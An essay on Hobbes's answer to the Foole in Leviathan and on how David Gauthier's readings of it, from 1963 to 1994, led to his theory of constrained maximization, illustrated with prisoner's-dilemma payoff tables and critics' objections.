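# David Gauthier on Hobbes's reply to the Foole and the origin of constrained maximization

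## The Foole's challenge and Hobbes's answer

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) argued that people should submit to a government with absolute authority, because life without one is worse. In chapter 15 he tries to refute an imaginary objector, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever the breaker gains by it.

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who taught at Toronto and then at Pittsburgh, and who studied throughout his career how morality relates to self-interest. The University of Pittsburgh's *David Gauthier in memoriam* credits his book *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) with reviving interest in Hobbes. Gauthier read Hobbes's answer to the Foole in several ways over the years, and scholars still dispute what that answer means. Alongside those readings, he developed his own theory, constrained maximization,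 of why rational people keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more.

### The state of nature and the laws of nature

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind", Hobbes describes the state of nature, in which people would live with no common power over them. They would be roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Two people who want the same thing become enemies if they cannot both have it. Each knows that others may attack, so striking first is often the safest course, even for someone who would be content with little.

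Hobbes calls this condition war, by which he means a known readiness to fight, not constant fighting, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. Nobody farms or builds under such a threat, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". No one there can act unjustly, because there is no law to break. Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever lived this way at once, but he thought that some peoples in America did, that kings are in this condition with one another, and that civil war shows what it is like.

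In the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes gives each person in the state of nature a right of nature, which is the liberty to use his own power to preserve his own life by whatever means he judges best. Almost anything might help a man against his enemies, so the right has no practical limit and extends "even to one anothers body". Nobody is safe as long as everyone holds such a wide right.

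In Hobbes's account, people leave the state of nature by following what he calls laws of nature, rules that they discover by reasoning and that forbid a person to do what would destroy his life. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to defend oneself by any means one can. The second is to lay down one's right to all things when others are willing to do the same, and to be content with as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. The third, which opens chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, is "That Men Performe Their Covenants Made".

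A covenant is an agreement under which at least one party performs later and the other trusts him in the meantime. Hobbes makes the third law of nature the source of justice. He defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, so nobody can be unjust where no covenant has been made.

The rest of Hobbes's political theory depends on this third law. People leave the state of nature by covenanting with one another to obey a sovereign, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, and the second law gives them a reason to make that covenant. But if nobody has reason to keep it, the covenant is, in Hobbes's phrase, "but Empty words", and the war goes on. Zenzinger adds in *The Resurgence of the Foole* that people who expect others to break their contracts will not enter into contracts at all. So Hobbes must show that keeping a covenant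 is reasonable in order to show that reasonable people would ever set up a government.

### The Foole's argument

The Foole's first words adapt a psalm, which Springborg (2010) quotes in *Hobbes’s Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*: "The fool hath said in his heart there is no God." Hobbes's Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, "and sometimes also with his tongue". He does not believe in God either, so Hobbes cannot answer him with the threat of divine punishment.

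The Foole argues in *Of Other Lawes of Nature* that every man's survival and contentment are his own business, so there can be no reason why he should not do whatever he thinks will promote them. Both making a covenant and breaking one may promote them. He concludes that breaking a covenant is not against reason when the breaker benefits.

The Foole grants that people make covenants, that they sometimes keep them and sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called injustice. He asks only whether injustice may sometimes agree with "that Reason, which dictateth to every man his own good". If it may, then either such an act was never really unjust or justice is not always a good thing, and the Foole does not seem to mind which.

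The Foole's examples involve very large prizes, especially a benefit that would put a man beyond the power of everyone else, so that he need not care about their blame or revenge. He asks about a man who could win the kingdom of heaven by unjust violence without anyone being able to hurt him for it. The pagans believed that Jupiter overthrew his father Saturn, yet they still took Jupiter for the punisher of injustice. According to the jurist Edward Coke, English law let the crown pass to an heir convicted of treason and wiped out the conviction at the same instant. The Foole concludes that if an heir kills the reigning king, even his own father, you may call it injustice or whatever you like, but it "can never be against Reason".

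The Foole's challenge is hard for Hobbes to answer because its premises are very nearly his own. The Foole says that all voluntary actions aim at the benefit of the person who does them. In chapter 14 Hobbes had written that the object of every man's voluntary acts is "some Good To Himselfe", and his right of nature leaves each person to judge what his preservation requires. Hobbes therefore has to show that someone who cares about his own good, and reasons correctly about it, will keep his covenants. He cannot reasonably reply that the Foole is selfish, or that promises bind however much keeping them harms the person who made them.

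### Hobbes's answer

Hobbes calls the argument specious and false. He first excludes promises exchanged by two people in the state of nature when neither has any security that the other will perform, because such promises "are no Covenants". He had explained in chapter 14 that words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger without the fear of some power that can compel, so whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void.

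In the two remaining cases, either the other party has already performed or there is a power that can make him perform. Darwall (2008), in *Hobbes IV*, points out that in both cases nobody needs to worry about whether the other side will do its part. The Foole therefore cannot plead self-defence. He has what he bargained for, or can be sure of getting it, and wants to know why he should perform in return.

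The first case can arise even in the state of nature. In chapter 14, Hobbes gives the example of a prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for his life. The captor does his part by trusting the prisoner and letting him go, and Hobbes holds that the prisoner must then pay. This seems to conflict with a remark in chapter 15, just before the Foole appears, that covenants become valid only once a civil power exists. Hobbes probably has mutual promises in mind there, since what voids them is the fear of performing first and getting nothing back, and that fear is gone once one side has performed.

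Within these limits, Hobbes says, the question is whether it is "against reason, that is, against the benefit of the other to performe, or not". He treats reason and benefit as the same thing, as the Foole does, and sets out to refute the Foole on those terms.

Hobbes first argues that if a man does something that foreseeably tends to his own destruction, profiting from an accident he could not have expected does not make the act wise. The Foole therefore cannot rest his case on successful villains such as usurpers who died old and rich, because the wisdom of their acts depends on what they could have expected when they acted. Darwall notes how much this concedes, since Hobbes does not claim that breaking a covenant always turns out badly.

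Hobbes then argues that in a state of war no one can hope to defend himself by his own strength or cleverness. Everyone needs confederates, who join together for defence and each expect the same protection from the alliance. So "he which declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him" can reasonably expect no protection beyond his own power, which is not enough to keep him alive.

Hobbes then applies this to the covenant-breaker. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can get into a society only "by the errour of them that receive him", and can stay only as long as they fail to see the danger of their mistake. If they exclude or expel him, he perishes. If they let him stay, he owes his life to mistakes that he could not foresee and should not have relied on. Like the man saved by an accident, he survives by luck, so his survival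 does not show that he chose well.

Hobbes also dismisses the example of winning heaven by injustice as frivolous, because the only imaginable way there is by keeping covenants. This would hardly persuade the Foole, who is an atheist. Hobbes argues more convincingly against winning a throne by rebellion, saying that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed and that, if he does, he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way. He concludes that keeping covenants is a rule of reason, since it forbids us to do what would destroy our own lives, and is therefore a law of nature.

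Later in the chapter, Hobbes distinguishes just actions from just men. A just man takes all the care he can that his actions may be just, and he remains a just man despite one or two lapses. An unjust man may behave well out of fear, but his will is shaped by "the apparant benefit of what he is to do". Hobbes therefore recognized and admired a settled disposition to keep covenants, though he thought the courage behind it rare. But he answers the Foole by appealing to the consequences of breaking a covenant, without using the idea of this disposition.

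### The challenge as a prisoner's dilemma

Modern readers often restate the Foole's challenge as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) describes the usual case, in which two prisoners, Jack and Zack, must each decide whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Gauthier recalls that he learned of the dilemma after giving a paper on the conflict between self-interest and morality, probably in November 1965. The philosopher Howard Sobel took him aside, sketched a table of the outcomes on a sheet of paper and told him that this was what his paper was about.

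In a covenant between two parties, A and B, payoffs range from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The values in between are illustrative. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **A breaks** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If B keeps the covenant, A gets 1 by breaking it and 2/3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1/3 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Breaking is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both break it and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by keeping it.

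In this table the parties choose at the same time, a situation Hobbes sets aside. In the case he does discuss, A has already performed, so the bottom row no longer applies and B faces no risk. B chooses between 2/3 for keeping the agreement and 1 for breaking it. The Foole asks why anyone would take the 2/3. As Zenzinger shows, if there is no good reply, A will not perform first. A can foresee that B will break the agreement, which would leave A with 0 for performing first and 1/3 for not performing. Hobbes's warning in chapter 14 about the man who performs first follows the same reasoning.

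Hobbes does not use these terms himself, and the prisoner's dilemma has critics as a model of the whole state of nature. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, report that both Gauthier and the political philosopher John Rawls used it that way. They object that Hobbes describes many people who would gladly live at peace and who attack only because they cannot trust their neighbours. Such people prefer mutual cooperation (2/3) to exploiting someone else's cooperation (1), but they lack assurance that others will cooperate. The objection is a good one, but it applies much less to the Foole, who already has that assurance and says he would rather break the covenant if he can profit from it.

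In terms of the model, Hobbes argues that breaking is worth less than 1 to B, because B has left out what happens afterwards. He doesn't ask B to settle for 2/3 when 1 is really available. Suppose B's breach has a probability *p* of losing him his confederates, and that their loss would set him back by *L*, in the same units as the table. Breaking is then worth 1 − *pL*, and keeping is the better choice whenever *pL* is greater than 1/3. Where there is a sovereign, punishment also makes breaking less valuable, and Hobbes requires it to be greater than the benefit people expect from the breach.

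For someone in a state of war, *L* is enormous. If it is 10, a risk of just over one in thirty makes breaking a covenant a bad bet. But if the risk is one in a hundred, breaking is worth 0.9 and the Foole is right by his own standard. Hobbes has to reply that nobody can reasonably count on such odds. This is convincing for a man who announces his principles or stakes everything on a rebellion, but much less so for one who breaks a single covenant in secret, with good grounds for thinking that nobody will ever find out. Hobbes writes that whoever breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks it reasonable, but the secret breaker has declared nothing to anyone.

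## Gauthier's readings of Hobbes's answer, 1963 to 1982

Between 1963 and 1982 Gauthier published two different readings of Hobbes's answer to the Foole. At first he thought the Foole miscalculated, because breaking a covenant is a worse bet than the Foole thinks. By 1979 he held that the Foole calculates by a standard the Foole gave up when making the covenant. Gauthier first set out constrained maximization between these two readings, in a 1975 paper.

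### Prudence and obligation

In his first book, *Practical Reasoning* (1963), Gauthier argued that all reasoning about what to do starts from what people want. Obligations are hard to fit into this view because they may require someone to do what he no longer wants. Hobbes faced the same difficulty because he tried to derive obligation from self-interest.

On Gauthier's account, a person who covenants takes on an obligation by giving up part of his right of nature. He does so out of self-interest, because he needs peace to stay alive. But his interest may later favour breaking the covenant, so Hobbes brings in a sovereign who punishes covenant-breakers. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), whose thesis *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* follows these early works closely, reports Gauthier's objection that the covenant then plays no part in obliging anyone. Someone who keeps his word only because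 he fears prison would have the same reason to obey if he had never given it.

Gauthier agreed with Hobbes that prudence can lead people to take on obligations, but concluded that those obligations "must provide independent, moral reasons for acting" if they are to bind anyone. Prudence cannot supply the reason to fulfil them, because by that time it may be more prudent to break them.

In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), Gauthier worked out how this leaves prudent people worse off. In his example, two nations, A and B, sign a disarmament pact that puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. A has a prudent reason to disarm only if B can see what A does, because B would then respond to a violation by rearming. Prudent nations therefore "adhere openly and violate secretly", although both would be better off if neither violated the pact secretly.

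Gauthier thought Hobbes was perhaps the first philosopher to look for a morality in which everyone gains from rules that sometimes require people to act against their own interest. But Hobbes could not admit that it is ever reasonable to put an obligation before one's own advantage, so he had to deny that the two really conflict. Gauthier described a "prudent but trustworthy man" who can do what Hobbes ruled out. Once this man has made an agreement that is to his advantage to make and keep, he thinks he ought to keep it even when breaking it would benefit him more.

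The prudent but trustworthy man is an early version of the constrained maximizer. He has to keep a pact only while he does better with both sides keeping it than with no pact. If A's scientists unexpectedly developed a missile defence that would let A dominate B, A would do better with no pact, so a prudent but trustworthy A would no longer have to keep it. In 1967 Gauthier did not think that an argument from self-interest could persuade anyone to be moral, and he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral "cannot have it".

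### The Foole as a poor calculator

Two years later, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), Gauthier gave his first full account of the reply to the Foole. Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, calls the book pioneering and says it started the long debate over whether the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier read the reply as an argument about expectations. A breach of covenant may turn out to benefit the person who commits it, but nobody can reasonably expect that it will.

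The payoffs from the earlier table, where a breach gains 1/3, show how breaking one's word can turn out well and still be a bad choice. If a breaker who is caught loses 2 in cooperation, breaking is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 1/6. At a chance of one in four, three breakers out of four get away with it and end up with 1, while the fourth ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. The average is 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 they would have had by keeping their word. Hobbes can therefore say that all four chose badly, even though, as the Foole can point out, three of them prospered.

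Uzan-Milofsky explains that Gauthier separated two problems. The problem of motivation is whether people who had reason to make a covenant also have reason to keep it. The problem of security is whether others can rely on them to keep it. If Hobbes's reply succeeds, it solves the problem of motivation, because it shows that people who reason correctly will keep their covenants. It leaves the problem of security unsolved, because passion and bad reasoning lead people to break them.

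In the same example, suppose the real chance of getting caught is one in four, but an overconfident man puts it at one in ten. He values a breach at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and breaks his covenant. He had good reason to keep it, but this does not protect the person who trusted him. If a sovereign adds a penalty of 3 for anyone caught, even the overconfident man values the breach at only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and keeps his word. Gauthier could therefore explain why Hobbes argues that people already have reason to keep their covenants and still insists on a sovereign to make them do so reliably.

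This reading stays close to chapter 15 and relies only on the self-interest that Hobbes and the Foole both accept. But it does not answer someone who breaks a covenant in secret. Uzan-Milofsky objects that a betrayal is less likely to be discovered in a large society, so the Foole may sensibly run a small risk for a large gain. Only the sovereign's penalty then gives him a reason to keep his covenant, so Gauthier's 1963 objection applies again.

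Gauthier did not think that Hobbes had escaped this difficulty. Hobbes explains obligation as the giving up of a right, which sounds like a moral idea, but in his psychology self-preservation is everyone's basic end. Together, these imply that nobody is obliged to keep a covenant once keeping it has become unreasonable for him. *The Issue of Validity in Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* (Herbert, 1975) reports Gauthier as holding that Hobbes's egoistic psychology invalidates his moral theory. Gauthier's book concludes that "from unlimited individualism only anarchy follows" and that the theory fails, although Hobbes deserves credit for the moral and political concepts he introduced.

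### "Reason and Maximization"

Economists assume that a rational person maximizes his utility, a measure of how far he gets what he prefers. In *Reason and Maximization* (1975), Gauthier questioned this assumption.

His answer depends on a distinction between independent action, in which each person decides separately, and interdependent action, in which people follow a way of acting that they have agreed on. Someone acting independently is rational only if he can expect at least as much utility from his act as from any other act open to him, a condition Gauthier called straightforward maximization. For interdependent action he proposed constrained maximization, a condition that an agreed act meets only if no combination of independent acts would give the agent more utility without giving somebody else less.

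Suppose A and B agree to keep their covenant, and each gets 2/3 by doing so. A could get 1 by breaking it, but only by reducing B to 0, so keeping the covenant meets the condition. If both break it, each gets 1/3 when each could have 2/3, so that outcome fails the condition. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Gauthier offered no sufficient one in the paper. An arrangement under which A breaks his word and B keeps his would also meet it, since B can get more than 0 only if A gets less than 1. But B would hardly agree to that when he can get 1/3 without any agreement.

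Gauthier granted that straightforward maximization is consistent but called it inadequate, because people who follow it cannot make agreements that require them to pass up a gain, even when such agreements would leave everyone better off. He then argued that people can change their conception of rationality, since they acquire it from society and human nature does not fix it. He called the capacity to choose a conception "a necessary part of full rationality". A straightforward maximizer who asks which conception would serve him best will choose constrained maximization. Once he adopts it, he judges his later choices by it, and so has a reason to keep an agreement he could profitably break.

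This was the independent reason Gauthier had asked for in 1963. It also reversed his 1967 view, since self-interest could now lead someone to become moral, though it still could not justify each moral act. The prudent man, he wrote, considers it "rational to become moral, but not rational to be moral", and can justify acting morally only after he has become moral.

Gauthier infers that the conception of rationality it pays to hold is the correct one, and this inference is open to dispute. Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) calls the assumption behind it the Inheritance Principle, which holds that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that express them. Derek Parfit rejected this principle. He allowed that someone may have a self-interested reason to acquire a disposition to keep agreements, but held that keeping a particular agreement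 at a loss may still be irrational. These claims are consistent because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts. If Parfit is right, the Foole can agree to become a man of his word and still insist that he acts against reason whenever he passes up a profitable breach.

Darwall thinks Parfit starts from an aim, that one's life should go as well as possible, and tests acts and dispositions separately against it, while Gauthier starts from what a fully rational person would be like and works out which acts are rational from that. But Gauthier also chooses his ideal person by asking which disposition benefits the person who has it. This is the same kind of test that Parfit uses, and Darwall sees a tension there that Gauthier had not resolved. Gauthier was not persuaded, and Parfit tried again in 2001. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* observes that most writers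 who think it always in our interest to act morally hold that morality and self-interest coincide. Gauthier conceded that a moral act may be worse for the agent, and that the agent may know this, which distinguishes his theory from the prudential answer to the Foole.

Gauthier did not credit Hobbes with this theory in 1975. As Uzan-Milofsky's quotations show, he treated Hobbes's man as the classic example of someone who cannot change his conception of reason. Such men see that it is rational to enter society, but only force keeps them there. A sovereign can make them behave as if they were acting on an agreement, but each still decides as he did in the state of nature. Gauthier wrote that the real difference between the state of nature and society "must be a difference in man".

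### Natural and conventional reason

Two years later, in "The Social Contract as Ideology" (1977), Gauthier discussed a passage from chapter 5 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes says there that no single person's reason is certain to be right, so people who disagree must accept an arbitrator's judgement. Some people demand that right reason settle a dispute when they mean only their own reason. Hobbes finds them as intolerable as card players who, after the trump suit has been set, treat whatever suit they hold most of as trump.

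Gauthier applied Hobbes's image of trumps to the social contract. The contract fixes one trump suit for everybody, and a man who follows his own interest treats his longest suit as trump instead. In 1977 Gauthier thought Hobbes had seen the need for a shared standard of reason but had failed to establish one, because Hobbes still treated reason as each individual's own instrument.

Gauthier withdrew this criticism in "Thomas Hobbes: Moral Theorist" (1979). In that paper, which Plata Pineda (2015) quotes at length in *La interpretación de Gauthier del argumento político hobbesiano*, Gauthier now called Hobbes the greatest of English moral philosophers and credited him with a "dual conventionalism". On this reading, people replace natural reason, each person's private judgement of his own advantage, with conventional reason, a shared standard they agree on. Conventional reason in turn justifies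 a conventional morality, the laws of nature, which limits what people would naturally do.

The argument rests on a link between right and reason. In the earlier *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes defines a right as the liberty to use one's natural powers according to right reason. The state of nature has no agreed judge of right reason, so each man must treat his own reason as right reason, and his right covers whatever he judges useful. If he gives up part of that right, he must also stop treating his own judgement as final. Gauthier rewrote the second law of nature accordingly. People must be willing, when others are too, "to lay down natural reason" and accept a standard that allows them only as much liberty as they would allow others. Their aim also changes from each person's own preservation to peace, which benefits them all.

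Gauthier called the laws of nature a convention, meaning a regular way of behaving that people follow partly because they know that most others follow it and expect it. A convention is pointless unless each person would rather most people followed it than ignored it, and redundant if each would follow it whatever the others did. The laws of nature are neither pointless nor redundant, because people cannot have peace unless most of them obey, and a man who obeys alone makes himself easy prey.

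Gauthier then asked whether such a convention would last. He called a covenant rationally stable if each party has reason to keep it provided the others do, and motivationally stable if each party's motives lead him to keep it on the same condition. The Foole denies that covenants are rationally stable, and he has a good argument. The laws of nature constrain a man only if keeping them is not always best for him when his neighbours keep them, and then he has no reason to keep them.

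Gauthier replied that this follows only if people keep using natural reason. Conventional reason gives a man reason to keep his covenant when others keep theirs, even though doing so stops him from doing what would benefit him most. But private advantage still tempts him, so Hobbes needs the sovereign's power to punish in order to make covenants motivationally stable.

On this reading the Foole may have calculated correctly. His error is that he still uses natural reason, which he laid down along with his right of nature. He is like a player who accepts hearts as trumps and then plays clubs as trumps because he has more of them. Using natural reason, he compares 1 with 2/3 and allows for the chance of getting caught. If he used conventional reason, he would compare a practice of keeping covenants, which gives both parties 2/3, with a practice of breaking them, which gives both 1/3. The chance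 of getting caught doesn't matter in that comparison, so Hobbes has an answer to the secret covenant-breaker, which he lacked on the prudential reading.

In *Three against Justice* (1982), Gauthier discussed the Foole alongside two other sceptics about justice: David Hume's sensible knave, who is honest except when he can safely profit from dishonesty, and Plato's Lydian shepherd, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gauthier now tied the second law of nature to the third. People decide how much liberty to keep by asking what each can expect when everyone acts on the same terms, not what he could gain by his own acts. Anyone who agrees to give up a liberty without intending to keep the agreement has not sincerely agreed. The Foole therefore cannot accept the second law, under which people make covenants, while rejecting the third, under which they keep them. This argument is effective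 against a man who plans from the start to break his covenant if it pays, but it has less force against one who covenants in good faith and later meets a temptation he had not foreseen.

Gauthier admitted that the resulting morality is minimal, since it obliges people to do only what mutual advantage requires. He counted this in Hobbes's favour because it shows that moral relationships are possible among people who take no interest in one another's interests, an idea he called one of the great liberating insights behind a free and democratic society.

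### Which came first

The dates suggest that Gauthier read his theory back into Hobbes. In 1975 he stated the theory and denied that Hobbes's man could live by it. In 1977 he thought that Hobbes had seen the need for a shared standard but had failed to supply one. By 1979 he thought that Hobbes had supplied it. Gauthier now had a theory that made the passage about trumps look important. The notes to his 1975 paper, *Reason and Maximization*, cite chapters 14, 15 and 17 of *Leviathan* but not chapter 5, where that passage appears.

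Uzan-Milofsky similarly writes that Gauthier returned to Hobbes in the late 1970s under the influence of his "freshly derived views", and could almost detect constrained maximization in *Leviathan*. She adds that she is not a Hobbes scholar and does not judge whether Gauthier's readings are accurate, so her evidence concerns only how his thought developed.

Hobbes influenced the theory of constrained maximization through the problem it was meant to solve. Gauthier had complained in 1963 that Hobbes gave people a reason to make covenants but no independent reason to keep them, and constrained maximization was an attempt to provide one. He drew on other sources for the solution. In 1967 he took from the philosopher Kurt Baier the view that moral rules are "designed to overrule self-interest" where everyone benefits from setting it aside, and he used the prisoner's dilemma to show how such rules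 could be possible. In the 1975 notes, he cites *Leviathan* and then the chapter of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) on how entering civil society transforms a person. Gauthier's demand for "a difference in man" is closer to that chapter than to anything he then found in Hobbes. When he published the theory in full in 1986, he denied that Hobbes had held it.

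## Constrained maximization as a repaired answer to the Foole

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive moral rules from the choices of people who each seek the best outcome for themselves. In Chapter V, he works out the terms that rational bargainers would accept. In Chapter VI, he asks whether they have reason to keep to those terms, beginning with the Foole, who agrees that making covenants benefits him and doubts only that keeping them always does.

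### What Hobbes never said

Gauthier found the basis for a better answer in Hobbes's remark that nobody knowingly takes a covenant-breaker as an ally. Hobbes could have told the Foole that keeping a covenant is rational even when breaking it would pay more, provided that people benefit from being disposed to keep covenants. "But this he never says", Gauthier writes in a passage that Zenzinger quotes. As long as Hobbes lets the Foole equate reason with the benefit of performing the covenant, Hobbes cannot refute him.

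In 1979 Gauthier attributed to Hobbes the idea of a conventional reason that people adopt in place of their own. By 1986, as Uzan-Milofsky explains, Gauthier thought that Hobbes had seen the difference between the two kinds of reason but did not believe that people could move from their own to the conventional one by themselves. In Gauthier's later view, Hobbes needs a sovereign to force the change on them, so he gives the Foole a political answer rather than the moral one Gauthier wanted.

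The repaired answer also deals better with the man who breaks a covenant in secret. On the prudential reading, he loses his confederates only if they discover the breach. On Gauthier's version, they judge his character and turn him away before he has done anything, so secrecy does not help him.

Constrained maximization is different from keeping covenants for the sake of one's reputation. Suppose two merchants trade every year, and one of them is about to retire and can cheat on the last deal. A merchant who has been honest only to keep future business will cheat, but a constrained maximizer will not. Gauthier says that the first kind of merchant "exhibits no real constraint", because he gives up a small gain now for a larger one later. By this standard Hobbes and the Foole reason in the same way, and Zenzinger concludes that they differ only in how far ahead they look.

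Zenzinger doubts that this is a fair complaint. Gauthier assumes that morality must constrain the pursuit of one's interests, but Hobbes only needs people to keep their covenants, whatever their reasons. Gauthier's other complaint, that a sovereign is burdensome, is stronger. If maintaining one takes 0.1 from both A and B, each gets about 0.57 instead of 0.67 from their covenant, and Hobbes's subjects also surrender nearly all their rights. People who could trust one another without a sovereign would do better. But as Zenzinger points out, Hobbes can reply that people can't trust one another without one, so Gauthier has to show that rational people would become trustworthy.

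### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps an agreement only if two conditions hold. The agreement must bring her close to a fair outcome, and she must expect to do better by keeping it than she would if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to keep it. Mintoff (1993) quotes the full definition in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. In the covenant between A and B, she gets 2/3 if both keep it, 0 if only she does, and 1/3 if neither does. She therefore keeps it only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do the same.

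Gauthier decides what is fair by comparing what each bargainer concedes with the most he could have claimed. The fair agreement is the one in which the largest proportional concession is as small as possible. For A and B, this means that both keep the covenant. In other cases, requiring fairness protects the constrained maximizer, since someone who accepted any terms slightly better than nothing would be easy to exploit.

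There is a simple argument that A should be a straightforward maximizer instead. If B will keep the covenant, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 and a constrained maximizer gets only 2/3. If B will break it, both kinds of maximizer break it too and get 1/3. Straightforward maximization therefore seems never worse and sometimes better.

Gauthier replies that the argument treats B's conduct as independent of A's disposition. If B is a constrained maximizer and can see A's disposition, B will cooperate only if A is a constrained maximizer too, so A has no chance of getting 1. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 from other constrained maximizers and 1/3 from everyone else, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1/3 from everyone.

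Real people cannot see one another's dispositions so clearly. Parfit had noticed that the 1975 version of the theory assumed they could. Gauthier responded with the idea of translucency, which means that people judge one another's dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer he meets.

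Without any cooperation or exploitation, everyone gets 1/3. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she meets someone of her own kind and they recognize each other, which has a probability of *rp*. She loses 1/3 when she meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 when he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, with a probability of *rq*. Their expected utilities are therefore:

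Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. This simplifies to *rp* > (*r* + 1)*q*, or *p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*. The table shows some results when *p* is 0.8.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | Chance of exploitation (*q*) | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
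|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.367 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| 3/4 | 0.3 | 0.508 | 0.483 |

Gauthier claimed that constraint is advantageous only where a significant proportion of people practise it. When half the population are constrained maximizers, they benefit only if they are more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to fall victim to a cheat. If nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, twice as likely is enough, but if only one person in ten is, the ratio has to be above eleven. If there are none, the first person to become one can only lose by it. Gauthier's argument therefore gives honest people a reason to stay honest but does not explain how a population of Fooles could begin to reform. This gap matters for Hobbes's state of nature, because Gauthier thought everyone in it was a straightforward maximizer.

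Franssen (1994) raises a related objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He argues that even after he corrects the model to allow for accidental exploitation, it suits only a single rational actor joining a population that follows fixed rules. The formula takes *r* as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose.

Gauthier thought that people have reason to get better at recognizing dispositions, which would raise *p* and make constraint advantageous more often. Uzan-Milofsky still considers translucency a very strong assumption and doubts that people can exclude a cheat even when they have spotted him. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids cannot take them against that rival and race clean against the others. Honest taxpayers cannot easily stop a tax evader from using the roads. If excluding cheats takes a lot of resources,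 Gauthier's solution has the same defect that he found in Hobbes's sovereign.

### From the disposition to the act

Suppose that A has good reason to become a constrained maximizer and does so. Once B has performed, A could get 1 by breaking the covenant. Gauthier held, against Parfit, that it is still rational for A to settle for 2/3, because A's disposition is rational. Heath (1996) says in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that critics were more sceptical about this than about any other part of the theory, because they doubted that rational agents would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices.

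MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why A should keep the disposition after B has performed. A acquired it to get B to perform, so by the same reasoning A should now become a straightforward maximizer again and then break the covenant. Zenzinger, following the philosopher Richmond Campbell, adds that B can foresee this and will refuse to perform.

Gauthier needs the disposition to be permanent. Zenzinger suggests that Gauthier might argue that only people who can't drop the disposition get its benefits, so anyone with reason to acquire it also has reason to give up the power to drop it. MacIntosh agrees that people would want their dispositions to be permanent, but he thinks this shows only that A had good reason to make himself act irrationally later.

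MacIntosh also asks what the disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit, that makes A keep covenants against his own preferences, but then A wouldn't be keeping them voluntarily or rationally. Or it might be a new preference for keeping covenants with people who share that preference. If A values keeping faith at 0.4, keeping the covenant is worth about 1.07 to him and breaking it is worth 1. He then keeps it willingly, but because he is doing what he most prefers, he isn't constraining himself. MacIntosh thinks the second interpretation is better. Gauthier expected upbringing to make people feel guilty about cheating, but he left such feelings out of his argument because he wanted to defeat a straightforward maximizer who had none.

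Parfit attacked the step from a rational disposition to a rational act with an example he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can no longer gain anything by threatening him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber has watched the man take the drug and needs no convincing. The disposition is still useful, but burning the manuscripts achieves nothing and is hard to see as rational.

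### Sincere assurances

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended the step again by examining what has to happen before anyone cooperates. In an example adapted from Hume, two farmers would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, so his neighbour would have to help him first. He is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where his reputation will not follow him, and he does not care about his neighbour. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so he can get her help only by sincerely assuring her that he will return it. But he cannot sincerely assure her of this if he knows that he will have better reason not to help her when the time comes.

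This is a good reply to part of MacIntosh's objection. The farmer can't plan to be trustworthy only until his crops are in, because that plan would make his assurance insincere. MacIntosh could still say that the farmer needs only to *believe* that he will have reason to help, and that this useful belief is false.

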